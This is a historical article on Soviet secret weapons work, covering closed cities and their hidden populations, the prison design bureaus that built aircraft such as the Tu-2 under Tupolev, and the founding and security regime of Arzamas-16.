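# Soviet Closed Cities and Secret Design Bureaus: How the USSR Sequestered Weapons Work

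## What closed cities, mailboxes and secret design bureaus were

From about 1930 until its collapse in 1991, the Soviet Union hid much of its weapons research by controlling where the researchers worked, and often where they lived. The best-known arrangement was the closed city, a town that people could enter, settle in and (in the early years) leave only with a permit, because of the secret work done there. Other secret plants and institutes were in ordinary towns, and the public knew them only by a post-office box number; Russians called such a workplace a "mailbox". A design bureau, KB or OKB in Russian, designed weapons or aircraft and built the prototypes, usually under a chief designer, and could be in a closed city or in the middle of Moscow. The secret police also ran design bureaus in prisons, known by the slang name *sharashka*, and staffed them with arrested engineers.

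Russia still has closed cities, which its law has called "closed administrative-territorial formations" (ZATO) since 1992. Many writers also use the abbreviation for closed cities of the Soviet period. The historian Siddiqi (2021), in *Atomized urbanism*, argues that the Soviet cities took over features of the Gulag, Stalin's system of labour camps, chiefly its physical isolation and its language of obfuscation. Gulag prisoners also did much of the building, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017).

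### Four kinds of place

In the narrow sense, a closed city is a fenced town around one secret plant, laboratory or base. The standard example is Arzamas-16, where physicists designed the first Soviet atomic bomb. Maps sold to the public showed no settlement or buildings at these sites. Most of these towns grew up with the plant, but not all did. Zarechny, in Penza province, was openly listed as a town in the 1959 census. On 3 March 1962 a government decree replaced it with a closed zone called Penza-19, according to *Парадоксы учета населения закрытых городов в СССР и последующая городская динамика*, by the geographer Райсих (2024).

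People also use "closed city" for large cities such as Perm, Vladivostok and Dnepropetrovsk (now Dnipro), which appeared on maps and had no fence. Soviet citizens could come and go freely, but foreigners could not, because Perm made artillery and aircraft engines, Vladivostok was the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet, and Dnepropetrovsk built missiles. According to an archived encyclopaedia article, *Closed city*, Perm opened well before the Soviet collapse, while Vladivostok stayed closed to foreigners until 1992.

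The boundary of a mailbox in an open city surrounded only the building, and life in the town outside carried on as normal. Staff passed a guard in the morning and went home to ordinary flats at night. The atomic project started more or less this way, in a small wartime laboratory in Moscow under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, before it had its own cities.

Open science towns were not closed cities, though they often appear on lists of them. The famous one is Akademgorodok, 25 miles south of Novosibirsk in Siberia. Builders started on it in 1958 to give scientists room for basic research away from Moscow. In *Sixty-Five Science Cities with Three Million People*, the American science administrator Schweitzer (2000) describes a 1964 visit that included two evenings in the home of the town's founder, the mathematician Mikhail Lavrentyev. Schweitzer did not get inside a nuclear city until 1994.

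Closed cities and science cities are easy to confuse. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History counts "academic cities" among the closed ones, and some Russian geographers treat the ZATO as a subtype of the science city. Siddiqi thinks it more accurate to say that the two categories overlap. That seems right, since a closed submarine base has no research institutes, and Akademgorodok, which had some twenty institutes finished or under way by 1964, was not fenced. The distinction is less clear around Moscow, where Schweitzer counts 29 science cities whose isolation varied with the sensitivity of their experiments. One of them, the biology town of Pushchino, never had much to do with defence. Open towns could also contain secret work. At Akademgorodok, Lavrentyev entertained American guests by smashing stacks of bricks with a high-pressure water gun, and Schweitzer never found out whether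 it was a weapon. The institutes there evidently did have military contracts, because by 1994 they were complaining of losing them.

### Names and numbers

A closed city's public name combined the name of a nearby city with a post-office box number, as in Arzamas-16 or Krasnoyarsk-26. The photographer Novikov (2016) reports in *ZATO* that residents had instructions to name only the nearest big city, so someone from Krasnoyarsk-26 would say they were from Krasnoyarsk.

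The numbers in the postal names carried no information, and in at least one case officials made sure of it. In the spring of 1946 the government founded Design Bureau No. 11 (KB-11) on the site of a former monastery at Sarov, about 60 kilometres from the city of Arzamas. Its first postal name was Arzamas-60. Because the number could reveal the distance, officials changed the name to Arzamas-16. In 1995 the residents petitioned for the old name, Sarov, which the city has used since.

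Besides its number, a closed city could have a proper name that outsiders never saw. On 17 March 1954 a secret decree gave five nuclear settlements the legal status of cities and the names Ozersk, Novouralsk, Lesnoy, Seversk and Zheleznogorsk. *The Double Name Use in Siberia Closed Cities in 1950* (Reut, 2014) traces the practice in Siberia, where Seversk was also Tomsk-7 and Zheleznogorsk was also Krasnoyarsk-26 until the early 1990s. *Муниципальное образование ЗАТО как структура управления* (Дубкова, 2014) explains that a 1994 order made Ozersk an official geographical name, forty years after the secret decree had conferred it. The usual statement that Chelyabinsk-65 "became" Ozersk in 1994 is therefore slightly inaccurate.

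### How many cities, how many people

When the ZATO law came into force in 1992, it covered 47 settlements, ten under the nuclear ministry and 37 under the Ministry of Defence. *Архипелаг «ЗАТО»* (1997) puts their population at about 1.5 million. The official number of closed cities was 42 in 2001, 45 in 2009 and 38 by 2019. The most recent count, given by a senator at a round table on 2 July 2026, is 38 closed cities with 1.2 million residents in 22 Russian regions, according to Российская газета's *В Совфеде предложили создать общую концепцию развития для закрытых городов* (2026).

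Siddiqi attributes these shifts in the count to changes in administrative definitions, and hardly any of them reflect cities being closed or opened. The count also rises if related categories are included. Евдокимов and Петряев (2024), in *Правовой статус специализированных муниципалитетов в Российской Федерации*, distinguish the 38 ZATOs from closed military towns and from Baikonur, the launch site that Russia rents from Kazakhstan, although the legal arrangements are related. A recurring claim that some fifteen more cities exist that Russia has never acknowledged is hard to assess because it comes without names or locations. All the official figures leave out the cities closed only to foreigners, the mailboxes in open towns, and everything in the other Soviet republics, such as the uranium town of Sillamäe in Estonia.

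Counting the people is harder, because Soviet statisticians hid them. The census had to add up, so officials credited the residents of closed cities to other places. When the Russian statistics agency published populations for the closed cities as of 1 January 1995, it revealed more than 1.1 million residents. That is well short of 1.5 million, but the 1994 order that released names and populations covered only 37 of the 47 settlements, which may explain part of the gap. No one has found a rule for where officials counted the hidden residents, and Райсих suspects that there was none and that each regional office decided for itself.

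Closed-city populations can still be estimated. For 1989, Райсих compared the official census results for large cities with corrected figures that the statistics agency printed in 2003, and took the difference to be residents of closed cities. Seversk has a population of zero in the census and 110,000 in the corrected table. About 32,000 of its residents had been counted in neighbouring Tomsk, and the regional totals suggest that most of the others were counted in Kemerovo province. No corrected table exists for earlier censuses, so the method estimates population from housing. It multiplies the number of flats in a closed town in, say, 1979 by that town's ratio of people to flats in 1989, then adjusts for how the ratio changed over the decade in closed towns with recorded populations. In a test sample of fast-growing open towns, flats and population correlated at above 0.96 from 1989 onward,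 which supports the method, though less strongly for the 1950s.

Soviet censuses therefore overstated the population of 21 Russian provincial capitals and 68 other towns. Some demographers later mistook the correction for a real decline and wrote that cities had emptied out in the 1990s.

Schweitzer puts the population of the ten nuclear cities at 760,000 around 2000, out of three million in 65 science cities of all sorts. The nuclear cities made up about a fifth of all closed towns but held at least half of the people living in them. Most of the other closed towns were naval, missile or test-range garrisons.

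### Five layers of isolation

Up to five barriers separated secret Soviet workplaces from the rest of the country. The fence was the visible one, and the workplaces differed mainly in how strict each barrier was.

The first layer is the site. Planners put the nuclear plants in remote parts of the Urals and Siberia, out of reach of enemy bombers and close to lakes and rivers that supplied cooling water. Guards secured the perimeter and checked passes, and mapmakers left the site off their maps. The official word for both the security rules and the staff who enforced them was *rezhim* ("regime"). At a mailbox in an open city, this layer was only a wall and a gate, while at a prison bureau it was the prison itself.

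Secret workplaces also belonged to organisations that outsiders could not identify. In August 1945 the atomic project came under a Special Committee led by Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, and from 1953 under a ministry with the deliberately dull name of Medium Machine Building (Minsredmash). On paper, the settlement that became Ozersk belonged to a state chemical works named after Mendeleev. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, military officials ran Ozersk, whereas Communist Party committees ran most Soviet towns.

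Restrictions began before a person was hired. Кузнецов (2008), in *Закрытые города Урала*, a history of the closed cities of the Urals based on declassified party archives, mentions special selection even for staff at the auxiliary facilities. Once hired, an employee needed a clearance, a graded permission to see secret work, and then saw only what the task required, a practice called compartmentation. According to Кузнецов, veterans of the nuclear industry never had a full idea of how large the complex was or how much their own part had mattered. Outside work, employees were still bound by rules about what they could say, and many faced limits on travel.

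On 1 March 1948 the government issued a 47-page manual on protecting state secrets, which Siddiqi (2023), in *The materiality of secrets*, treats as the blueprint for every later Soviet workplace. It required each enterprise to have a secret department, later called the "First Department", in direct contact with state security. It confirmed three grades of secrecy, and most of its 33 sections dealt with where documents could be and who could move them. Siddiqi argues that once information was typed, officials became more concerned with controlling the sheet of paper than the content. At Arzamas-16 the authorities did not trust typists, so scientists wrote their reports by hand. Outside the workplace, a censorship office called Glavlit kept a list of subjects banned from print, which was itself secret and ran to 183 pages by 1987. Until the late 1980s, published accounts of the Soviet nuclear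 programme all stopped at December 1946, when an experimental reactor started up. The government regularly announced that it could answer an attack with nuclear missiles, but no Soviet reader could have found out where the warheads came from.

Finally, money and supplies reached these places through separate channels. In a foreword to the same history of the Urals cities, the historian V. N. Novoselov writes that the atomic project paid well above other industries, that the cities received food at the rations set for Moscow, and that prizes made some scientists millionaires. The science cities near Moscow got housing money and theatre tickets. Schweitzer adds that housing still ran short nearly everywhere, so the privileges were relative. These privileges were the one layer that Akademgorodok fully shared with Arzamas-16, which may be another reason people confuse the two.

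### From the first prison bureaus to the 1992 law

- **About 1930:** the secret police begin putting arrested aircraft engineers to work in design bureaus inside prisons.
- **20 August 1945:** two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet leadership creates the Special Committee for the atomic bomb.
- **April 1946:** the government founds KB-11 at Sarov, the future Arzamas-16.
- **June 1947 to April 1948:** new secrecy rules follow one another quickly: a decree on state secrets, the workplace manual, and a new way of addressing private and official mail in the plutonium settlement that became Ozersk.
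- **17 March 1954:** five nuclear settlements secretly become cities.
- **1958:** construction of Akademgorodok begins.
- **3 March 1962:** Zarechny drops out of public view as Penza-19.
- **14 September 1981:** five naval towns, four of them on the Arctic coast, receive the status of closed cities.
- **Autumn 1991:** Western newspapers report the existence of the ten nuclear cities.
- **14 July 1992:** Russia adopts the law on closed administrative-territorial formations.

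The law was welcome in the nuclear cities, which were short of money at the time. Kudrik (1998), writing for the environmental group Bellona, explains that a town with the new status could keep the taxes it collected instead of sending them to Moscow. Even after the law passed, Russian maps and reference books omitted some or all of the closed cities through the 1990s, and showed them consistently only after the 2002 census.

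## The prison design bureaus that built aircraft for the secret police

Prison design bureaus predate the closed cities by more than fifteen years. Their nickname, *sharashka*, comes from a slang phrase for a badly run or bogus office. The first prison bureaus for aviation appeared when the ordinary design offices were far behind schedule.

On 7 September 1929 the Revolutionary Military Council, which ran the armed forces, sent a letter complaining about the delays to the body in charge of industry and to the secret police. *Авиапромышленность СССР в 1921-1941 годах* (Мухин, 2006) reproduces the text. According to the council, Soviet designers needed from one to three years or more to produce a new aircraft, while designers abroad, even in Poland, needed six to eight months. One engine was 28 months behind plan. The new R-5 reconnaissance aircraft let so much exhaust into the cockpits that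 its crew might faint on a long flight. The council was angriest with Plant No. 25 in Moscow, where the designer Nikolai Polikarpov worked.

The letter called for more money, foreign engineers and strict accountability for the heads of the design offices. It did not call for arrests, but the police had been holding Dmitry Grigorovich, a seaplane designer, since 1928, and they arrested Polikarpov the month after the letter. Polikarpov was a priest's son, according to Iofe Center's *Polikarpov Nikolay Nikolaevich*, and most aircraft designers then came from social backgrounds the new state distrusted. A late prototype could therefore easily pass for sabotage, or "wrecking" in the official vocabulary.

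The police set the two men and other arrested engineers to work together, first in Moscow's Butyrka prison and then at an aircraft factory. Their I-5 fighter flew in April 1930, and factories later built about 800. On 15 May 1930 the secret police and the industrial authorities issued a secret circular on using convicted "wreckers" in production. The prisoners were to work on police premises and be given the books and equipment they needed.

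Polikarpov and Grigorovich were freed in 1931. The secret police went on to use prisoners from other fields. In Leningrad, according to the Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia, imprisoned architects worked on the secret police's own headquarters in 1931–32. In a former convent at Suzdal, about nineteen specialists in plague and tularaemia worked on biological weapons. The police had been running design offices for seven years by late 1937, when a popular account, Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki*, says the idea began. It describes scientists in the Lubyanka prison offering weapons in exchange for being spared Siberia, and some prisoners may have made such offers.

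### The arrests of 1937 and 1938

Andrei Tupolev was the country's most important aircraft designer and, from January 1936, also chief engineer of the department that ran the aviation industry. The police came to his office late on the evening of 21 October 1937. Duffy and Kandalov (1996), in *Tupolev*, give the fullest account of what followed. Interrogators at the Lubyanka accused him of sabotage and espionage, and he confessed under torture. He then spent about a year in Butyrka prison, in a cell built for four that held forty others. The police arrested his wife Julia soon afterwards and kept her in the same prison for 28 months.

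According to Moscow gossip, Tupolev's alleged crime was hiding bomber drawings in the wing spars of the ANT-25, the aircraft that flew to America in 1937, and selling them to the German manufacturer Messerschmitt. Duffy and Kandalov point out that the drawings would have weighed 500 to 800 kilograms, and that weight was so tight on the flight that the pilot had removed safety equipment to reduce it.

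*Причины массовых политических репрессий против инженерно-конструкторских кадров в авиапромышленности СССР в 1937 г.* (2021) attributes the mass arrests of aircraft engineers mainly to hostility towards educated people in much of the Soviet establishment, workers' dislike of specialists trained under the tsar, and the strain of financing risky development in a poor country. Prototypes often fail, and a state short of money and under pressure could mistake the failures for theft or treason.

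Siddiqi's research on the sharashka raises the possibility that the police sometimes arrested people for their skills. In David-Fox's summary of the argument (*From Bounded to Juxtapositional*, 2016), the secret police believed that forced labour cost almost nothing, and so targeted professions useful to the camp economy, such as geologists, whom they "recruited" by arrest for mining. The order of events suggests otherwise for Tupolev's colleagues, because the police broke up the industry's leading team first and then had to search for its members.

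In 1938 Beria, then rising to the top of the secret police, created a department for prison design bureaus. Its aviation office was Central Design Bureau No. 29, or TsKB-29, which came to hold more than 150 specialists. In late autumn the police moved Tupolev from Butyrka prison to the bureau's first site, at Bolshevo near Moscow. He had agreed to work on the condition that he receive a letter from his wife and that his children stay in the family home with their nurse.

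### Inside TsKB-29

Bolshevo was a small fenced camp in the forest, with a barracks, a kitchen and a building full of drawing boards. *Aviation design in the Gulag and the development of the Tu-2* (Kinville, 2016) describes how the police divided the prisoners into four teams. Tupolev's old colleague Vladimir Petlyakov, who was arrested along with him, led work on a high-altitude fighter. Vladimir Myasishchev's team worked on a high-altitude bomber, Dmitry Tomashevich's on a single-engined fighter, and Tupolev's on a dive bomber. The projects were numbered from 100 upwards, probably because STO, the initials of the police's Special Technical Department, also spells the Russian word for "hundred".

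To fill his team, Tupolev listed the people he needed, and the police searched the prisons and camps for them. Leonid Kerber, an expert on aircraft radio, arrived this way. According to Iofe Center's *Kerber Leonid Lvovich*, he was arrested on 30 April 1938, sentenced to eight years in August, sent to a camp in the Arkhangelsk region, and transferred to TsKB-29 at the beginning of 1940.

The police arrested Sergei Korolev, the future head of the Soviet space programme, in June 1938 and sent him to a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far north-east, where he lost many of his teeth to scurvy. He reached the prison bureau TsKB-29 in September 1940 and worked under Tupolev, who had supervised his diploma project. In 1942 the police moved him to another prison bureau, in Kazan, to work on rocket boosters for aircraft. They released him in 1944.

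By the time Kerber and Korolev arrived, the bureau had moved back to Moscow, to Plant 156, formerly Tupolev's own factory. Tupolev slept on the sixth floor and worked on the third and fourth, and a covered passage led to the workshops. Free employees worked beside the prisoners every day. Most treated them as friends in trouble, and some took risks to help them.

A designer normally signed a drawing to show that he had finished his part and took responsibility for it. Prisoners had no right to a name, so the police gave each one a numbered rubber stamp to use instead. Tupolev's number was 011, and everyone else on his project had a number whose digits added up to eleven, such as 065, 074 or 092.

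The prisoners' main reward was better treatment than they would have received in a camp. The writer Lev Kopelev, who worked in a sharashka after the war, said in a description quoted by Lateral that guards addressed prisoners politely, the rooms were warm, the beds had sheets, and the food was "better than many eat on the outside". These conditions were attractive only by comparison, and Kopelev also described the beatings that made prisoners grateful for them.

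Release could follow success, but prisoners could not rely on it. Petlyakov went free in 1940, after his aircraft had flown. On 28 May 1940, two and a half years after Tupolev's arrest, the Supreme Court sentenced him in closed session to fifteen years with no appeal. The authorities pardoned him and twenty colleagues on 9 July 1941. Their aircraft had just finished its air force tests and Germany had just invaded, so it is hard to know which mattered more. Kerber was released on 5 May 1941 and stayed at TsKB-29 as a civilian employee.

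Much of what people know about daily life there comes from Kerber's memoir. The Soviet authorities suppressed much of his 1973 biography of Tupolev, according to HistoryNet, and the uncensored text later appeared in the United States as *Stalin's Aviation Gulag*. Kerber is a good witness to what he saw, such as the routine at Plant 156 and how people behaved under guard. But he arrived only in 1940, so his account of Bolshevo came from others, and he could not know what Beria and Stalin said to each other. He was also Tupolev's friend and, from 1953, his deputy.

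The other accounts are not fully independent of that circle either. Kandalov spent 54 years with Tupolev and his bureau, and his stepfather was a prisoner on the dive bomber team. Documents that might settle disputes are often missing, because nearly all the bureau's pre-war records were lost in 1941 as the Germans approached Moscow. Soviet historians could not fill the gap. Mukhin notes that censorship forced V. B. Shavrov, who wrote the standard history of Soviet aircraft design, to leave out the prison bureaus.

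### The Tu-2, from order to front

Beria first ordered Tupolev to design a four-engined dive bomber that could cruise at 10,000 metres, which required a pressurised cabin, and dive at 50 to 70 degrees at 900 kilometres an hour. Tupolev's team, which numbered 24 by April 1939, unanimously agreed that it was nearly impossible to build. Tupolev argued for two engines instead and, with considerable difficulty, persuaded Beria. In September, Germany's use of Stuka dive bombers in Poland showed what smaller aircraft could do. That autumn the team received an order for Project 103, a fast twin-engined dive bomber that became the Tu-2.

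The police hindered even work they wanted done. At Bolshevo the team built a full-size wooden model in the forest. Pilots from a nearby airfield mistook it for a crashed aircraft and reported it, and the local police ordered the prisoners to pull it down. Tupolev had to explain what a mock-up was for, and the model was eventually hidden under a camouflage net. Engineers also needed to visit factories that made parts. The police allowed one visit, saw how warmly the factory staff received the prisoners, and from then on fetched the information themselves. Their officers had no technical training and often mixed up the data so badly that it was unusable.

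The prototype flew about fifteen months after the order. Duffy and Kandalov give the date as 22 December 1940, while Kinville puts it in January 1941. With its intended AM-37 engines, the aircraft reached 635 kilometres an hour at 8,000 metres, and air force testers preferred it to Petlyakov's bomber for its speed, bomb load, defensive guns and manoeuvrability. Then the government stopped production of the AM-37, and the team had to refit the aircraft with a different engine, which cut its top speed to about 540 kilometres an hour, at a lower altitude. Meanwhile, the war forced the whole bureau to move to Omsk in Siberia.

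The air force formally adopted the Tu-2 in March 1942, and a few reached the front that year. Crews liked it, but it was too complicated for front-line conditions, and at the end of 1942 the military switched the Omsk factory to Yak-9 fighters. The designers then simplified the aircraft, halving the weight of the electrical wiring, shortening the hydraulic lines from 447 metres to 112, and saving about 400 kilograms in all. Tu-2s did not reach the front in large numbers until June 1944, nearly five years after the order, when the German army was already retreating.

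The prisoners produced an excellent prototype, but they had been released by the time they redesigned it into a version the air force could use in quantity. This timing matters when judging the prison bureau.

### Did coercion produce good engineering?

Lateral calls the sharashki "a stunning success" and credits the threat of punishment with making the prisoners focus. Its main evidence is a secret police report listing twenty completed weapons projects, twelve of which went into mass production. The best known is Petlyakov's Pe-2, which began as a high-altitude fighter and became a dive bomber when the leadership changed its mind. More than 11,000 were built, a major contribution to the war effort.

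The figure of twelve out of twenty is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the police drew up the list themselves and included only projects that had come to fruition. Projects that get that far have decent odds of success anywhere. Across the whole industry in 1940, 23 new or modified aircraft were in state trials and ten designs went into mass production, according to Kostyrchenko's *The Aviation Industry of the USSR*.

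Free bureaus were working on the same problems at the same time. Kostyrchenko counts 30 aircraft design bureaus in 1939, with 3,166 design engineers by the end of a three-year expansion. When the government introduced new names for its latest combat aircraft in December 1940, the list included the Yak-1, MiG-1, MiG-3, LaGG-3, Il-2 and Pe-2. Prisoners had designed only the Pe-2. That is a respectable share for a group of about 150, but they were among the most experienced people in the industry. The prisoners were not obviously faster, either. The MiG-1 flew in April 1940, within months of the start of design work, although a fighter is simpler than a twin-engined bomber.

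Soviet workers outside the prisons also faced coercion. From June 1940 any factory worker could be prosecuted for lateness, and Stalin personally edited an order that made breaking production rules a crime against the state. David-Fox notes that several historians of the camps, including Siddiqi, now doubt that a sharp line separated free from forced labour under Stalin. The prison and free design bureaus therefore differed in their degree of coercion, and comparing them shows no clear advantage for the more coercive prison bureaus.

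The engineers' earlier careers are probably the best evidence that fear does not explain the quality of the aircraft they designed in prison. Before their arrest, Tupolev's team had already designed the TB-3 heavy bomber and the SB, one of the main Soviet bombers of the late 1930s. In prison they needed the same things as before: capable colleagues, a workshop, and an airworthy engine. The police could supply the colleagues and the workshop because they had taken them away. Duffy and Kandalov suggest that the prisoners cooperated out of patriotism as war approached, fear for their families, and knowledge of what the camps were like. But Tupolev's most valuable contribution in the case of the four-engined dive bomber was to contradict Beria.

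The arrests also kept these people from design work for long periods. Tupolev lost about a year in a cell, Kerber more than a year and a half between arrest and transfer, and Korolev over two years. The police shot others, including the aircraft designer Konstantin Kalinin in 1938 and, in January of that year, Ivan Kleimyonov and Georgy Langemak, who had run the rocket institute where Korolev worked. In 1937 and 1938 they also arrested as "fascist spies" nearly all the German engineers who had stayed at the Junkers company's Moscow factory after the Soviet state took it over in 1926. These losses cannot be measured against the prison bureaus' output because nobody knows what the dead would have built.

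Some of Soviet aviation's weaknesses in 1941 had causes other than the arrests. Мухин argues that Soviet aircraft had caught up with the world's best by the mid-1930s and fell behind again by 1938 mainly because German industry was better at precision manufacturing and components. In May 1940, air force commanders complained that engines were the main obstacle to progress. Prison and free bureaus had to use the same engines.

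### Expansion after the war, and abolition

During the war the secret police also used prisoners for work outside aviation. Chemists in a Kazan bureau worked on gunpowder and rocket weapons, and a bureau in Leningrad's Kresty prison designed artillery. Шевырин describes, in *Неизвестные страницы судеб ученых особых конструкторских бюро*, other bureaus in the camps of Molotov province, now Perm, whose prisoners also produced important defence inventions.

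The prison bureaus continued after the war. In 1946 the police opened Laboratory B by Lake Sungul in the Urals to study radioactive materials and their effects on living things. Its staff included German prisoners of war. Kopelev and the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn were prisoners at Marfino, in Moscow, where Solzhenitsyn set his novel *In the First Circle*. On 9 November 1949 the interior ministry ordered new prison bureaus for a wide range of civilian research, particularly in remote regions. The largest planned expansion therefore came in peacetime, for work with no military urgency, which fits Siddiqi's point about the belief that prisoners' labour was cheap.

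It lasted less than four years. Stalin died in March 1953, and the government abolished the police department in charge of the bureaus the same year. By then Tupolev had long been running his own design bureau again, with many of the same people. The state officially cleared his name in the mid-1950s and, by the Iofe Center's dates, Kerber's in 1992.

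## Arzamas-16, the first closed city for nuclear weapons design

The prison bureaus held designers who were serving sentences, but in 1946 the government also put free scientists behind a fence to design the atomic bomb. They could not stay in Igor Kurchatov's laboratory in Moscow because the city was unsuitable for test explosions, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet "Los Alamos"*. Their first bomb worked by implosion, in which a shell of explosive squeezes a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction runs through it. The explosive has to go off on all sides at almost the same instant, and the designers needed many trial blasts to achieve this. Chernyshev (2025), a scientist at the laboratory's successor, reports in *Role of Academy of Sciences in Atomic Project* that they used more than 100 tonnes of explosives on the first bomb.

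### A munitions plant in a monastery

Officials began looking in 1945 for a settlement fairly near Moscow that had a defence plant with plenty of land, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1946 году основано КБ-11, будущий ядерный центр Арзамас-16*. They chose Sarov, about 400 kilometres east of the capital, where Plant No. 550 had made shells for Katyusha rocket launchers during the war. The plant stood in a monastery famous as the home of Saint Seraphim. The Soviet authorities had closed the monastery in 1927, and the secret police later ran a colony for young offenders there. A forested nature reserve next to the site gave the laboratory room to expand.

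The physicist Yuli Khariton arrived with colleagues on 2 April 1946. On 9 April, *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, Establishing Design Bureau No. 11* (1946) formally turned a section of Kurchatov's laboratory into KB-11. Khariton became chief designer, and Pavel Zernov, a deputy minister of transport machine building, became director.

Even in this top-secret order, officials called the bomb a "jet engine". On 21 June 1946, they used more code words in *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525*, calling plutonium "heavy fuel" and ordering a munitions institute to develop synchronous "spark plugs". These were detonators (Bukharin, Cochran and Norris, *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities*, 1999). Other outside bureaus worked on the casing and a device to detonate the bomb at the right height.

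The June order also exempted KB-11 from much of the paperwork that could have revealed its size. The interior ministry could start building without approved plans or cost estimates and charge its actual costs. KB-11 did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities, and it submitted its accounts only to the head of the agency that ran the atomic project. The planners still wanted the scientists to keep up with science, so they promised the laboratory up to 5,000 books from state stocks and 5,000 dollars for subscriptions. They also promised extra pay and food.

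### The fences and the permit zone

The government gave two leaders of the atomic project and the ministers of state security and the interior two weeks to work out how to guard the site. It let the interior ministry take as much as 110 square kilometres of land. The closed area eventually covered 232 square kilometres, more than twice the area of Paris, according to the physicist Bukharin in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*.

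A permit zone surrounded the closed area at Sarov. Villagers in the zone needed a passport and a permit, and the authorities barred former criminals from living there. Outsiders could not stay overnight, hunt, or even pick mushrooms and berries. A double fence enclosed the closed area, which contained the town, a great deal of woodland and several separate technical areas for research, production and explosive tests. Each technical area had its own double or triple fence and armed patrols, and living in the town did not give a person the right to enter the laboratory. The government also banned flights over critical nuclear sites.

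Stalin signed a decree on the site's security in 1947, when the site had 1,400 guards. Chernyshev gives KB-11's entire staff that year as 1,285, of whom only 36 were researchers and 86 were engineers or technicians, so there were more than eleven guards for every person doing technical work. The decree also ordered state security to step up its work in the surrounding districts.

### The prisoners who built the city

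In late 1947, the largest group at Sarov was the roughly 10,000 prisoners building it. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who later became the country's best-known dissident, first went there in 1949. *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a Moscow Times article by the biologist and historian Zhores Medvedev, quotes Sakharov's description of a modern research institute in "symbiosis" with a large prison camp. Guards with dogs escorted the prisoners to work.

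These builders knew where the site was, which the fence could not hide. Bukharin describes a rule that barred the police from sending nuclear sites any prisoner with a sentence under five years or with less than three years left to serve, so that nobody would soon go home with this knowledge.

But prisoners with long sentences had little to lose. Sakharov wrote that about fifty former soldiers escaped from the Sarov camp in an uprising, and that three divisions of interior ministry troops surrounded and destroyed them. Three divisions would be many thousands of men, so the story was probably exaggerated. Afterwards, by his account, the authorities replaced the long-term prisoners with people serving shorter sentences. This made another revolt less likely, but it brought back the problem the rule was supposed to prevent.

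The problem became acute in 1948, when the government amnestied prisoners with shorter terms. According to a history of the city cited in Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, 2,292 people left the camp on 30 August. The authorities expected most of them to stay on as civilian workers and would not let them leave the site, but many said openly that they had served their time and did not want to be in prison again. On 7 December the interior ministry ordered that all 2,000 prisoners "freed from work" on the project be sent to a special camp in the Magadan region, on the Pacific side of the country.

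Medvedev concludes that the 2,000 were the amnestied builders. That is plausible, but "freed from work" could also mean convicts whom the project no longer needed. Sakharov writes in his memoirs that the authorities sent released prisoners into permanent exile in Magadan, which supports Medvedev's main point. Bukharin, however, writes that prisoners who still had time to serve when building work ended went to the Arctic camps at Vorkuta. He adds that even after their release they had to live in the far north or Central Asia, and that only in 1955 could some return to central Russia. Both accounts may be right about different groups.

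Soldiers made up much of the rest of the construction force. On discharge they signed an agreement to keep silent for 25 years, and state security had orders to hire them for other secret building projects.

Khariton acknowledged in 1993 that prisoners had built Arzamas-16 and indicated that this did not trouble him, according to a passage reprinted by Jewish Currents.

### Who worked there, and how freely they could argue

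The Communist Party's Central Committee helped choose the permanent staff. Candidates went through what Bukharin calls double selection: somebody already in the atomic project recommended them, and then state security investigated their background. Recommendation gave the scientists some say over their colleagues. It also made them responsible for the people they recommended, which must have encouraged caution. German specialists were useful elsewhere in the atomic project, but the planners kept them away from weapons work because most of them would eventually go home.

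New residents learned the security rules on arrival and signed a pledge of silence. The pledge covered the city, its work, and anything that might help an outsider find the place, such as the route there or the names of nearby towns, rivers and lakes. Residents could not telephone friends or relatives outside. Censors read all letters, and the authorities encouraged newcomers to write few.

Despite all this, Chernyshev describes a "special atmosphere of intellectual freedom" at KB-11. Chernyshev works for the institute and has reason to think well of its past, but other evidence supports his account. Hargittai writes in *Tale of two laboratories* that Stalin's campaigns against scientists and Jews threatened many physicists between 1948 and 1953, and that the weapons project protected those it employed. When the theorist Yakov Zeldovich got into trouble in Moscow, he found refuge at Arzamas-16.

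Khariton would have failed almost any ordinary security check. He was Jewish, he had studied at Cambridge, and his mother lived in Palestine. The Soviet state had expelled his father, who was living in the Baltic states when it annexed them. It arrested him in 1940 and sent him to the Gulag. Khariton nevertheless led the scientific work for 46 years, evidently because the state would relax its selection rules for someone the project badly needed.

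Sakharov tested the limits of this tolerance. According to the biographical site sakharov.space, he turned down an invitation to join the Communist Party in 1965, while he was working at Arzamas-16, saying he would be more useful to the country outside it. In the spring of 1968 he wrote an essay on war and peace, ecology and freedom of expression. The extract from his memoirs in Time's *Sakharov* describes him handing a copy in Moscow to Zhores Medvedev's brother Roy, a historian. The two men wrote notes instead of speaking, in case someone was listening. On 18 May Sakharov visited Khariton and told him about the essay.

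Sakharov could safely tell his superior that he was writing an essay about free expression, which few Soviet employees would have risked. But after the essay appeared abroad, he lost his weapons work, and in 1980 the government exiled him to the city of Gorky.

Scientists seem to have had the most freedom in technical matters, where the state had a practical interest in hearing objections. Chernyshev notes that experts in the atomic project had to review each other's work. But surveillance continued, and Khariton recalled that "Beria's people were everywhere."

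### When residents could leave

According to Bukharin, residents of the closed nuclear cities could at first leave only on business, with rare exceptions for treatment at a sanatorium or a family emergency. The security director had to approve each trip, and security officers checked how long the traveller stayed away.

By 1954 a site's director could, with state security's agreement, let selected workers leave for a holiday, medical treatment or study. They had to get their route approved and sign another promise of silence. Workers who spent their holiday inside the city received a bonus of half a month's salary, which was cheaper than watching them travel and caused less resentment than a ban.

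In 1957 every resident of Sarov received a pass to leave the city for one day at any time, though a single day limited how far they could travel. By then the Soviet Union had nuclear-armed missiles that could reach Western Europe, so the rules relaxed only after the most urgent work was over.

Many of the first scientists had not expected to stay so long, and some later said they had hoped to finish the bomb and then leave quietly. The 1946 order had encouraged such hopes by reserving the homes that staff and their families already had elsewhere. This mattered greatly to Muscovites, because living in the capital required an official registration that was hard to regain. Some prominent scientists eventually left Arzamas-16 to keep theirs. Senior people had easier lives. Khariton travelled in a private railway carriage, and Hargittai describes his life as luxurious isolation in a "golden cage".

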